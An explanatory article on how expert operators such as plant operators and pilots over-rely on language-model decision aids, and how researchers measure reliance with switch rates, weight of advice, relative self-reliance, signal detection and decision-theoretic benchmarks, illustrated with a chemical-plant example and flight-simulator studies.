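# Over-reliance on language-model decision support by expert operators, and how to measure it

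## Over-reliance and why language-model advice is hard to check

A person over-relies on a decision aid when they follow its wrong advice despite having the means to reject it. Psychologists and engineers have studied this problem for decades in people who work with alarms, autopilots and diagnostic software. It now arises with large language models (LLMs), programs trained on text that answer questions and give advice in ordinary language. Employers have begun to give LLMs to pilots, plant operators, air traffic controllers, physicians and security analysts, who remain responsible for their decisions.

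An invented case shows why a language model's advice can be hard to check. On a night shift at a chemical plant, the flow of cooling water to a reactor drops and the temperature starts to climb. The operator has about ten minutes before the protection system shuts the unit down, and she has two other alarms to deal with. She asks the plant's LLM assistant for help. Within seconds she has a well-written answer that gives a clogged strainer at the pump inlet as the likely cause, recommends switching to the standby strainer, and cites a procedure. But the diagnosis is wrong, and the procedure is for a neighbouring unit. The actual cause is a control valve that has drifted shut, which she could see from its position indicator on a screen two clicks away. She sends a colleague to the strainer, and the reactor shuts down before anyone looks at the valve.

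### Terms

Most of the vocabulary for such cases is older than LLMs.

| Term | Meaning | In a control room | In a cockpit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision aid | Any system that advises a person who keeps the final decision | A display ranks the likely causes of an alarm | An electronic checklist proposes a procedure for an engine fault |
| Over-reliance | Following wrong advice that one had the means to reject | The operator accepts "clogged strainer" with the valve position on the next screen | The crew accepts a dry-runway landing distance just after the tower has reported standing water |
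| Under-reliance | Rejecting or ignoring right advice | The operator dismisses a true leak warning because last week's was false | The crew overrides a correct low-fuel prediction with a rough guess |
| Automation bias | Letting an automated cue replace one's own search for information | The operator reads the diagnosis and never opens the trend displays | The pilot reads a fault message and skips the scan of the engine instruments |
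| Complacency | Reduced monitoring of a system that has usually worked | After months without trouble, the operator glances at the automatic level control once an hour | On a long cruise, the crew stops comparing the fuel computer with its own log |
| Commission error | Acting on wrong advice | The operator closes the wrong valve because the aid named it | The pilot shuts down a healthy engine after a false fire warning |
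| Omission error | Missing a problem because the aid did not flag it | A vessel slowly overheats below the alarm limit and nobody notices | Ice builds up while the ice detector stays silent |

Automation bias and complacency are habits that can lead to commission and omission errors. Over-reliance has the extra condition that the person had the means to do otherwise. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) apply the same condition in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, in their example of a programmer who accepts code with a security hole despite having the knowledge to reject it. Experimenters often drop the condition and count every wrong answer a person accepts as over-reliance. This does little harm when anybody could solve the task with patience, but it matters a good deal when the person has ten minutes and no second source.

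### Why people stop checking

One explanation for why a trained operator would skip a screen two clicks away is that other tasks take up their attention. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on automated systems and decision aids, all of which predate LLMs, and concluded that complacency appears when several tasks compete for the operator's attention. On this account, operators attend to the tasks they must do manually and gradually stop monitoring the system that usually runs well by itself, without having to decide to stop. The review found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals.

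The other account holds that people choose, often half-consciously, to check advice when checking seems worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this account in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right exactly 80% of the time. When the AI gave only its answer, people accepted more wrong answers as the mazes got harder. Highlighting the AI's proposed path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which took the most work to solve alone, but made no clear difference in the smaller ones. Paying more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. The participants were members of the public with only a few dollars at stake, so the studies show that effort and rewards can affect over-reliance,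 but not how much they would affect a pilot's.

The accounts overlap because the burden of checking includes attention. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models readers deciding whether to trust, verify or ignore a research paper, and defines the burden of a check as the attention it takes multiplied by how scarce attention is at that moment. In the chemical plant, two more alarms make attention scarcer, so the same look at the valve becomes a greater burden. This may also explain why instructions to be careful achieve so little, since they don't reduce that burden.

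Kuhle's rule for verifying rather than trusting carries over directly. Let *p* be the chance, in the operator's belief, that an answer is wrong, *L* the loss that she avoids by catching the error, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking pays when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a check takes five minutes and an uncaught error loses 2,000 minutes of production, about 33 hours. Checking is worthwhile as long as *p*, the operator's estimate of the chance that an answer is wrong, stays above 5/2,000, or 1 in 400. Suppose she starts as if she had already seen ten answers, one of them wrong, and updates the tally after each check. After *n* correct answers in a row, *p* is 1/(10 + *n*).

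| Correct answers in a row | Believed chance of error | Expected saving from one check | Cost of one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 | 200 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 90 | 1 in 100 | 20 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 390 | 1 in 400 | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 790 | 1 in 800 | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes |

After 390 correct answers, the time the operator expects a check to save equals the time it takes, and after one more she has no reason to check. Doubling the loss from an error only delays this point to 790 answers. Her reasoning is sensible, but stopping can still be a mistake. If the assistant errs once in 200 answers, a check saves ten minutes on average and is still worth the five minutes it takes. Yet about one in seven operators using such an assistant would see 390 correct answers in a row and stop checking, after which they would no longer find the errors that would make them start again.

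Real people probably stop checking sooner. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, offered students a choice between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is similar to choosing whether to spend time on a check to avoid a rare disaster. Of the students who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned the odds by sampling outcomes. Small samples were part of the reason. Across all the problems in the study, 78% of the people who sampled saw the rare event less often than its true odds implied. If an assistant errs once in 200 answers, an operator who judges it by her last 20 has about a 90% chance of recalling no errors.

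People may over-rely on an LLM even without a long run of good answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with an LLM that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently right assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the right assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%, a difference that was not significant. Reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of error. The questions were puzzles in physics, logic and probability that most people find hard, so experts should do better in their own fields. But they may still lack feedback, because many wrong answers in operational work do no visible harm at the time.

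The loss in the formula is also the loss the operator feels, which can differ from the plant's. In the example above, an operator who feels only a tenth of the plant's loss stops checking after 30 correct answers instead of 390. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a fully rational worker whose stake in the outcome differs from the employer's. Such a worker can delegate a task to an AI with little or no checking even when the employer would want a check. The model also has sharp thresholds, so a tiny difference in skill at spotting errors can determine whether a worker does a task by hand or delegates it.

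### What changes when the advice comes from a language model

An alarm covers one variable. It has a threshold, a false-alarm rate the plant can measure, and a sensor someone can inspect. A computed recommendation, such as a landing distance, answers one kind of question from known inputs. An LLM accepts any question the operator can type, which makes the tally in the calculation above less informative. Four hundred correct answers about where to find a procedure are weak evidence that the LLM's advice about a falling cooling flow is correct, but both kinds of answer appear in the same window and the same style, so it is natural to count them together.

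Language models' errors are uneven even between questions that look alike. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four commercial models from the first half of 2026 the same statistical evidence, which was too thin to support any causal claim. The models avoided a causal conclusion in 92 to 100% of trials when the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, but in only 7 to 18% when it asked for practical advice. The scenarios concerned business decisions, but operators' questions are also nearly always requests for practical advice. People also have trouble predicting where the errors will occur, because they tend to expect a machine to find the same tasks hard that they do. Papenmeier and colleagues, cited in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), found that people judged a model less accurate when it failed at tasks described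 as easy. An LLM's success on a hard question doesn't show that it will get an easy one right, though it is tempting to assume so.

An LLM also supplies an argument with its answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, which most tasks do not allow. The explanations in the maze studies were unusually helpful because a wrong path visibly ran through a wall. A paragraph about strainers has no such visible error, and parts of it may be correct. The operator could have confirmed that the cited procedure exists, that strainers clog and that a clogged one reduces flow, and become more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

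Reviewing what an AI wrote can also take effort away from looking for what it left out. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) describes this problem in safety engineering, where an analyst reviews a list of hazards that an AI has drafted. Going through the list is a finite task with visible progress, while the search for missing hazards has no clear end. Siddique guesses that 60 to 70% of the analyst's effort goes to the list. The paper is theoretical, but it plausibly explains how a tidy LLM answer could lead to an omission error.

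An answer's tone is little help in judging whether it is correct, because LLMs can present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as fact, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out. A German participant in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), who uses chatbots for translation in her legal practice, found wrong results so believable that she had trouble telling them from right ones. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw LLM answers without any marking of uncertainty showed no significant difference in how much they checked right and wrong answers. Some kinds of marking helped people target their checking better. The wording of an answer can also change how much people rely on it.

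Finally, the quickest way to check an LLM is often to ask another one. In *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), an analysis of Reddit posts about AI legal advice, 9.8% of the posts described comparing the output of several LLMs. This catches some errors, but it is not verification in the strict sense, which means checking against a source that does not depend on the aid. Models share mistakes, so a second LLM's agreement about the strainer is much weaker evidence than a look at the valve. Kuhle cites a comparison of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues in which, on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

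### Advice that is tedious to check and advice that nobody can check in time

The formula so far assumes that a check always finds the error. Kuhle's model allows for imperfect checks. If *h* is the chance that a check catches an existing error, the condition becomes *p* × *h* × *L* > *c*. This condition can fail in two quite different situations.

Advice that is tedious to check has a high *c*. The answer to a question about an interlock may be on page 40 of a manual, where anyone who reads the page can confirm it. Operators may start checking again if they have a direct link to the passage, someone to help, or a stronger sense that the outcome matters. If checking stays tedious, people may also give up on the tool. One participant in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) stopped using LLMs to find research papers because weeding out invented ones took as long as searching by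 hand.

When nobody can check advice in time, *h*, the chance that a check catches an error, is near zero. For example, a crew may ask whether an unusual pair of failures makes it unsafe to extend the flaps, when the manual has no entry for the combination. If the advice is wrong 1 time in 100 (*p*) and following wrong advice loses 2,000 minutes (*L*), a check that catches nine errors in ten saves 18 minutes on average, while one that catches one in a hundred saves 12 seconds. Raising the stakes or urging diligence does almost nothing. The crew can only choose an action that would be safe even if the advice were wrong, or delay until they can check it properly.

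People do not always notice when they cannot check a language model's advice. In a small pilot study, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), participants believed ChatGPT's solutions more often than they could prove them. Their ability to prove the solutions tended to decline as the problems became more complex.

Following wrong advice that one could not have checked is not over-reliance as defined here, however bad the outcome. Fok similarly distinguishes judging reliance by its outcome from judging it by the strategy behind it. A crew that chooses the option more likely to be right, and turns out to be wrong, has failed only by the first standard. Giving the crew an aid whose advice it cannot check is a separate decision, for which the airline is responsible.

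### Trust, reliance and over-reliance

Researchers often ask people how much they trust an aid because asking is easy. But trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that the two are not linearly related, since people also rely on a system to save time or reduce workload. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, many people kept using chatbots they knew to be unreliable. One participant said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." Ratings can even be lower for measures that help. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which making people deliberate reduced over-reliance, but the people who benefited rated those measures worse.

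Reliance, in turn, is not a measure of whether the advice was right. Suppose two operators each receive 100 answers, ten of them wrong and all of them checkable, and each accepts 90. The first rejects exactly the ten wrong answers, while the second accepts all ten and rejects ten correct ones. Their reliance is identical, and they might well give the assistant the same trust rating, but only the second operator over-relied, and did so on every wrong answer.

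## How reliance on advice is measured

To tell those two operators apart, researchers need to know which of the assistant's answers were wrong. To measure how much the assistant influenced each operator, they also need to know what the operator would have decided without it. They usually find out by asking for each decision before and after giving the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used this design. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so researchers know much more about how to measure reliance than about how much experts rely on advice.

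### Answer, advice, answer

The design comes from research on how people use advice from other people. It has four steps.

1. Researchers choose cases with known right answers and prepare advice for each, some of it wrong.
2. The participant studies a case alone and gives an answer.
3. The participant sees the aid's advice.
4. The participant gives a final answer, which may be the first answer, the aid's answer or a third one.

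Suppose a plant operator diagnoses 200 simulated faults this way, with an aid that is right about 160 of them and wrong about 40.

| Aid's advice | Operator's first answer | Operator's final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Keeps it | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the aid's right answer | 35 |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the wrong answer | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps it | 18 |
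| Wrong | Right | Switches to the aid's wrong answer | 12 |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer as the aid's | Keeps it | 6 |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | Keeps it | 4 |

Her accuracy rises from 70% (140 cases) to 81.5% (163 cases), so the aid is a success by the most common measure in the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. But she also abandons 12 of the 30 correct answers that wrong advice contradicts, or 40%.

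### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the aid's. The operator's rate is 163 out of 200. Her accuracy happens to be the same, but the two figures count different cases. In 116 of the 163 matching cases, she gave the same answer before she saw the advice, so her agreement rate could have been 58% (116 out of 200) without any influence from the aid.

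The switch rate is the share of decisions in which a person replaces their first answer with the aid's. The operator switched 47 times, in 23.5% of all decisions, or 56% of the 84 where she and the aid disagreed. Studies that use different denominators can't be compared directly. The switch rate isolates the aid's influence, but it doesn't separate the 35 switches that helped from the 12 that did harm.

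For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

The weight an operator gives to advice is the change in her estimate divided by the difference between the advice and her first estimate. If she first estimates that a tank will overflow in 20 minutes, the aid's estimate is 12 minutes, and she settles on 14, the weight is (14 − 20) / (12 − 20), or 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully.

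*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) used this measure in an experiment with 400 people recruited online. Participants estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans a jar held, saw advice from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, and estimated again. They moved at least slightly towards the advice in 79.7% of trials, more than halfway in 60.7%, and nearly all the way in 32.7%. Any of these could serve as the "reliance rate", so a study has to state its threshold. The formula can also give extreme values when the first answer is close to the advice. One participant went from 600 to 4,480 after advice of 544, which gives a weight of −69.3. Bo and colleagues discarded values that extreme.

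### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

None of these measures separates good influence from bad. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of ratios that do:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

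The operator's relative AI reliance is 35/50, or 0.70. Her relative self-reliance is 18/30, or 0.60, so she abandoned 40% of the right answers that the AI's advice contradicted. With only 30 such cases, the estimate is rough, and the 95% confidence interval for the share she kept is about 42% to 75%.

Both ratios are necessary because a change in the aid can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people accepted right advice more often when explanations included similar examples than when they listed the important features. But people shown similar examples also gave up more of their own right answers than people shown no explanation. An overall score can hide this because, when an aid is usually right, anything that makes people accept more of its advice tends to raise the score. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026)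 found that adding explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2 to 4 percentage points, yet people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%).

The same reliance can therefore improve accuracy with one aid and reduce it with another. The operator gains 35 correct answers from 160 pieces of correct advice, or 0.22 each, and loses 12 from 40 pieces of wrong advice, or 0.30 each. If she kept responding to advice in the same way, an aid would improve her accuracy only if it were right more than about 58% of the time. Many experiments make half the advice wrong to collect enough errors, and in such an experiment the aid would lower her accuracy by 4 percentage points.

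Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 online participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from a simple text classifier. They chose reviews so that half the advice was wrong. Without explanations, participants corrected 30% of their wrong answers after right advice and kept 72% of their right answers after wrong advice. Their accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9%. Highlighting the words behind each prediction raised the 30% to 39% and left the 72% roughly unchanged. Participants used too little of the classifier's good advice, which a measure of over-reliance alone would not show.

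Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the person and the aid together outperform either of them alone. The operator meets this standard because she is right in 81.5% of cases with the aid, compared with 80% for the aid alone and 70% for her alone. The standard is reasonable for judging a team's average performance, but it is a weak measure of safety, since she meets it despite following the aid's advice in 18 of the 40 cases where it is wrong.

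The ratios leave out every case in which the operator's first answer already matched the advice, because nobody can tell whether the operator relied on the aid or on their own judgement. This excludes the six cases in which the aid repeated the operator's own mistake, although the advice may still have done harm by discouraging a second look. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can make people scrutinise its reasoning less. In crashes caused by wrong flap settings, crews have likewise had a wrong belief confirmed, with no change of answer for an index to count.

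Bo and colleagues' definition of self-reliance also includes cases in which the person and the aid gave different wrong answers. They treat keeping the original answer as correct in these cases because switching would not have helped. The operator's relative self-reliance by their formula is 22/34, or 0.65. They divide the rate of following helpful advice by the rate of following unhelpful advice, which for her is 0.70/0.35, or about 2. A result of 1 would mean that she followed helpful and unhelpful advice equally often.

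### Signal detection

If the operator rejects more wrong advice after the plant's managers tell her to be more suspicious, she may have become better at recognising errors, or she may be rejecting more advice, right or wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates these two possibilities.

Here the signal is wrong advice and the response is to reject it. Across all 40 cases of wrong advice, the operator's final answer differs from the aid's in 22 (18 + 4), so her hit rate is 0.55. She also rejects right advice in 15 of 160 cases, a false-alarm rate of 0.094. Let *z* convert a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0. Then her sensitivity, *d′*, and her criterion, *c*, are:

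*d′* = *z*(0.55) − *z*(0.094) = 0.126 + 1.318 = 1.44

*c* = −½ × [*z*(0.55) + *z*(0.094)] = −½ × (0.126 − 1.318) = 0.60

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies signal detection theory to LLMs that audit other LLMs. It describes *d′* as how far apart flawed and sound work look to the judge, and *c* as where the judge draws the line between them. If the operator's *d′* were 0, she would reject right and wrong advice equally often. Her criterion, *c*, is above 0, so she needs fairly strong evidence against the advice before she rejects it.

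If a warning moved her criterion to 0 and left her sensitivity (*d′*) at 1.44, she would reject about 31 of the 40 wrong answers instead of 22, but also about 38 of the 160 right ones instead of 15. To reject more wrong answers without also rejecting more right ones, she needs a higher *d′*, which might come from better training or an independent instrument.

Whether her criterion is too lenient depends on the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the standard rule for the best threshold, which in this case is:

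threshold = (right advice / wrong advice) × (cost of rejecting right advice / cost of accepting wrong advice)

The operator should reject advice when the evidence in front of her is at least a certain number of times more likely if the advice is wrong than if it is right. The aid is right four times as often as it is wrong, so this threshold should be 4 if accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice are equally harmful. Her actual threshold is *e* to the power *d′* × *c*, or about 2.4, so in that case she is slightly too suspicious. She is too trusting if accepting wrong advice is more than about 1.7 times as harmful as rejecting right advice, and in a chemical plant it could easily be far more harmful.

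The sensitivity of 1.44 also partly reflects her own knowledge of the job. It includes 110 cases in which she accepted right advice that matched her own answer, which took no skill at judging the aid. Her *d′* falls to 0.78 when it is calculated from only the 80 cases used in Schemmer and colleagues' ratios, and this figure better describes how well she distinguishes right from wrong advice when it contradicts her.

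Real people may do even worse. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions. The participants included dermatologists and doctors with at least five years' experience of colonoscopy. The aids gave a classification or a probability, with no conversation. Participants adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it disagreed with them and was right, and kept their own right answer 80% of the time when it disagreed and was wrong. Those rates imply a *d′* of only about 0.43 and a strong tendency to reject the AI's advice. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so people would have done better on average by accepting more of its advice. Participants who were better at the task without AI were not systematically better at judging the advice, which is a reason not to assume that expertise will protect people.

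Signal detection measures need care when there are few planted errors and when papers define the positive response differently. Someone who catches both of two planted errors has a hit rate of 1, for which *z* is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of planted errors, giving a rate of 2.5/3, or 0.83. Berger and colleagues count acceptance as the positive response, so a positive criterion in their paper means reluctance to accept. It means the opposite for the operator, whose hits are caught errors.

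### The right amount of reliance when the aid is better

In the example, the operator is right 70% of the time on her own and the aid is right 80% of the time, so she could reach 80% by accepting all its advice. Her actual accuracy with the aid is 81.5%, only 1.5 points better than that. The next questions are how much she should rely on the aid, and whether her problem is how much advice she accepts or which advice she accepts.

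Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, answer both questions by comparing a person with an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. Their baseline is the score from always following the person or always following the aid, whichever is higher, which here is 80%. Their benchmark is the score of the rational decision-maker, who chooses between the two answers case by case. They then calculate the score that decision-maker would get if forced to side with the aid exactly as often as the real person did. The benchmark minus this constrained score is the loss from relying too much or too little. The constrained score minus the person's actual score is the loss from accepting the wrong advice, which they call discrimination loss.

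The results depend on what the operator could have known. A rational decision-maker with perfect hindsight would choose the right answer whenever she or the aid had it. Suppose instead that an independent instrument reveals the aid's error in 20 of the 30 cases where the operator was right and the aid was wrong, and that nothing distinguishes the other 10 from cases where the aid is right.

| | Every error is recognisable | An instrument exposes 20 errors |
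|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 95% | 90% |
| Best share of disagreements to settle in the aid's favour | 60–64% | 76% |
| Operator's actual share | 56% | 56% |
| Best accuracy possible at that share | 93.5% | 84.7% |
| Loss from relying too little | 1.5 points | 5.3 points |
| Loss from accepting the wrong advice | 12 points | 3.2 points |

Nearly all of her loss comes from failing to tell good advice from bad if she is judged with hindsight, but most of it comes from rejecting advice she had no good reason to doubt if she is judged on the information she could realistically have had. Schemmer and colleagues note that if an aid's errors have no recognisable pattern, the best policy is to follow either the person or the aid, whichever is more accurate on average.

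Guo and colleagues would say that the operator under-relies in both columns, because they compare her overall rate with the best one. She can still over-rely on particular pieces of wrong advice. Judged by outcome, she did so in all 12 cases in which she gave up a right answer. A stricter standard considers what she could have known and counts only the cases that the instrument would have exposed. At most ten of the 12 were impossible to check, so between two and 12 were over-reliance by this standard. To narrow that range, an investigator would have to know not only her final answers but also which information was on her screens and whether she had time to look at it.

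These calculations treat all mistakes as equally bad. Guo and colleagues instead score decisions by their payoffs, so a plant can give a missed fault more weight than an unnecessary inspection, which changes the best amount of reliance.

Their reanalysis of earlier experiments shows why the distinction matters. In one, online participants answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that the AI's explanations had failed to help because participants over-relied on it. Guo and colleagues found that participants relied on the AI more than was ideal, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to accept its advice on, so telling people to trust the AI less would not have addressed the main problem. In another experiment,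 on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from consulting them. Such an experiment is of little use for measuring how well people and an aid combine their strengths.

### How a first answer changes reliance

Asking for an answer before showing the advice makes most of these calculations possible, but it may also change the behaviour under study. Someone who has already worked through a case has a reason to question advice that contradicts their answer, and may also be reluctant to change that answer. Bo and colleagues chose this design partly because they thought online workers who saw the advice immediately would have little incentive to engage, which would inflate measured over-reliance.

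Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that compared the two arrangements directly. Members of the public predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Some saw an algorithm's prediction together with the case, while others answered first, then saw the prediction and could revise their answer. Those who answered first came closer to relying on the algorithm the right amount, but they were slightly worse at telling when its prediction was better than their own. Answering first may make people more cautious without helping them recognise errors.

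*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that people usually follow wrong advice less once they have made a decision. Experiments in which participants answer before seeing the advice therefore probably understate over-reliance in practice, because an operator with three alarms sounding is likely to ask the assistant before forming her own diagnosis. Answering first could also protect her less when the assistant is conversational, because it can respond to her answer. In the paper's own experiment, the benefit of deciding first did not appear when the explanation addressed the person's choice directly and argued that the AI's was better.

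Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing two groups, one that works without the aid and one that sees its advice from the start. If both resembled the operator, the unaided group would get 30 of the 40 wrong-advice cases right and the advised group 18. The difference of 12 estimates the harm without requiring anyone to give a first answer, but it is a net figure and cannot show which individuals changed their minds. The advised group might also get fewer than 18 right, which the answer-first design could not reveal.

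### Questionnaires, checking and decisions

Questionnaires are quick and can be used with people at work, where the right decision isn't always known. But self-reported reliance predicts behaviour only moderately. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Confidence ratings can also mislead. Bo and colleagues found that in some conditions participants' confidence rose more after they made the wrong choice about whether to rely on the LLM.

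Records of what a person checked show how they reached a decision. If the plant's software logs which displays the operator opens, researchers can distinguish a right answer she verified from one she accepted without checking, even though the final decisions are identical. Suppose the log shows that she opened the relevant instrument in nine of the 12 cases where she gave up a right answer. Reminding her to check would do little good, because she already checks but misreads what she finds. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend tracking whether people open sources and ask follow-up questions, because frequent acceptance with little checking can be a sign of over-reliance before any error occurs.

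More checking is not always better. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested LLMs on simulated decisions about when to trust, check or help a partner. In one set of tasks, the models made 108 unnecessary checks, and for 61 of these, no result could have improved the later decisions. The study did not test people, but the same logic applies to a log of an operator's clicks. An operator who opened a screen that repeats the assistant's own data would appear to be verifying the advice but would learn nothing new.

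Of the three measures, only final decisions show whether wrong advice led to a wrong action. Using them requires a known right answer, which in practice often means planting errors, and they don't show why the person went wrong. Combining logs with decisions makes up for some of these weaknesses. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) links how people behave during chats with an LLM to separate measurements of their over-reliance, and identifies five behaviour patterns that correspond to it. If such patterns hold for experts at work, they could warn of over-reliance where nobody has planted an error.

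### What the indices miss in long conversations

All of the indices assume one piece of advice, with one decision before it and one after. A conversation with an LLM rarely has this form. The operator might ask what could explain a rising temperature, read five possibilities, ask about two of them, mention a pressure reading, and arrive at a diagnosis after ten exchanges. She never had an independent first answer, and no single message contained the advice. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, the model may have influenced her by framing the problem well before it recommended anything.

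She may also accept only part of an answer, such as the assistant's diagnosis but not the repair it suggests, yet an agreement rate still counts her as either agreeing or disagreeing. Ibrahim and colleagues propose recording which parts of an answer people adopt and how that changes over the conversation. For written work, such as an incident report, they suggest measuring how similar the person's draft and final text are. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) also explores similarity as a measure of AI influence, since earlier studies mostly used multiple-choice decisions with right and wrong answers. Similarity shows how much text a person may have taken from a model, but someone still has to judge whether that text was wrong and whether the writer could have known.

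Omissions are harder to detect. If the operator asks only about pumps, the assistant may answer every question correctly and never mention the valve that has drifted shut. She accepts all ten correct answers, so she gets a perfect score on the indices even though she has missed the fault that is overheating the reactor. To find this kind of error, researchers have to compare her final diagnosis with the actual fault and check whether an unaided operator would have looked at the valve.

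Long conversations also contain less evidence than their length suggests, because a person who has accepted an early mistake is likely to build later decisions on it. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) warns that analysts often treat successive turns as independent when they are not. If 20 conversations contain ten decisions each, and decisions within a conversation have a correlation of 0.3, the usual correction for clustered data reduces the 200 decisions to the equivalent of about 54 independent ones.

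Researchers can approximate the original design by pausing the conversation at intervals and asking the operator for her current diagnosis. This would show when she adopted a wrong idea and which message came just before. But having to commit to her own answer at each pause may reduce the over-reliance that the researchers want to measure.

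## Airline pilots and faulty decision aids before language models

Flight simulators make over-reliance easier to measure, because researchers can introduce an error at a chosen moment and know in advance which response is right. Psychologists working with NASA did this in the 1990s with a false engine-fire warning, and a German team did it in 2024 with a system that helps pilots choose an emergency airport. Both groups gave professional pilots wrong advice about their own job, which few experiments have done, but neither used a language model.

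### A false engine fire

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had pilots fly simulated flights on which the automation sometimes failed. The pilots flew "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the older dials. Sometimes the automation did not announce a problem, which could lead to omission errors, where pilots miss a problem because nothing alerts them to it. Other failures could lead to commission errors, where pilots act on wrong information from the automation. The best known of these failures was a false warning of an engine fire.

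In the test, described in Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the researchers reminded them that five other indicators could show an engine fire. The aircraft's central display for engine readings and crew alerts then showed a fire warning that the other instruments did not confirm. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, or all of them according to Parasuraman and Manzey's review. Yet on a questionnaire after the flight, the same pilots answered that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running if there were no other signs.

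Some pilots also remembered evidence that had never existed. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, reports that they recalled several indicators confirming the fire and used them to justify the shutdown. A 2001 study of air crews found the same false memories. Mosier attributes them to experience, which can lead pilots to see what they expect to see. But the pilots described their reasoning only afterwards, so they may have misread the instruments during the flight or filled in a sensible reason later. Recording where they looked could help to show which happened. Either way, pilots' answers after a flight are a poor measure of whether they cross-checked a warning.

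### Bias or sound procedure?

A pilot who acts at once on a fire warning may be right to do so. Airlines have pilots memorise the first steps for some emergencies, and *Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items* describes these steps as time-critical and crucial to continuing the flight safely. But shutting down a healthy engine also carries risks, and crews have made situations worse by responding wrongly to engine trouble. A Flight Safety Foundation (1999) report on such responses cites a 1994 crash in North Carolina, in which a commuter airline captain lost control of the aircraft after a suspected engine failure.

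Whether the shutdown was reasonable depends on how strongly the lack of a fire signal from the other indicators counted as evidence against a fire. Suppose that nine in ten fire warnings are genuine, and that ignoring a real fire is 50 times as harmful as shutting down a healthy engine. Then the pilot should shut the engine down if the chance of a fire is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. Suppose also that the five other indicators never give false alarms, and that each detects a real fire independently of the others.

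| Share of real fires each indicator detects | Chance of a fire when all five are silent | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22% | Shut down the engine |
| 70% | 2.1% | Nearly even |
| 80% | 0.3% | Leave it running |

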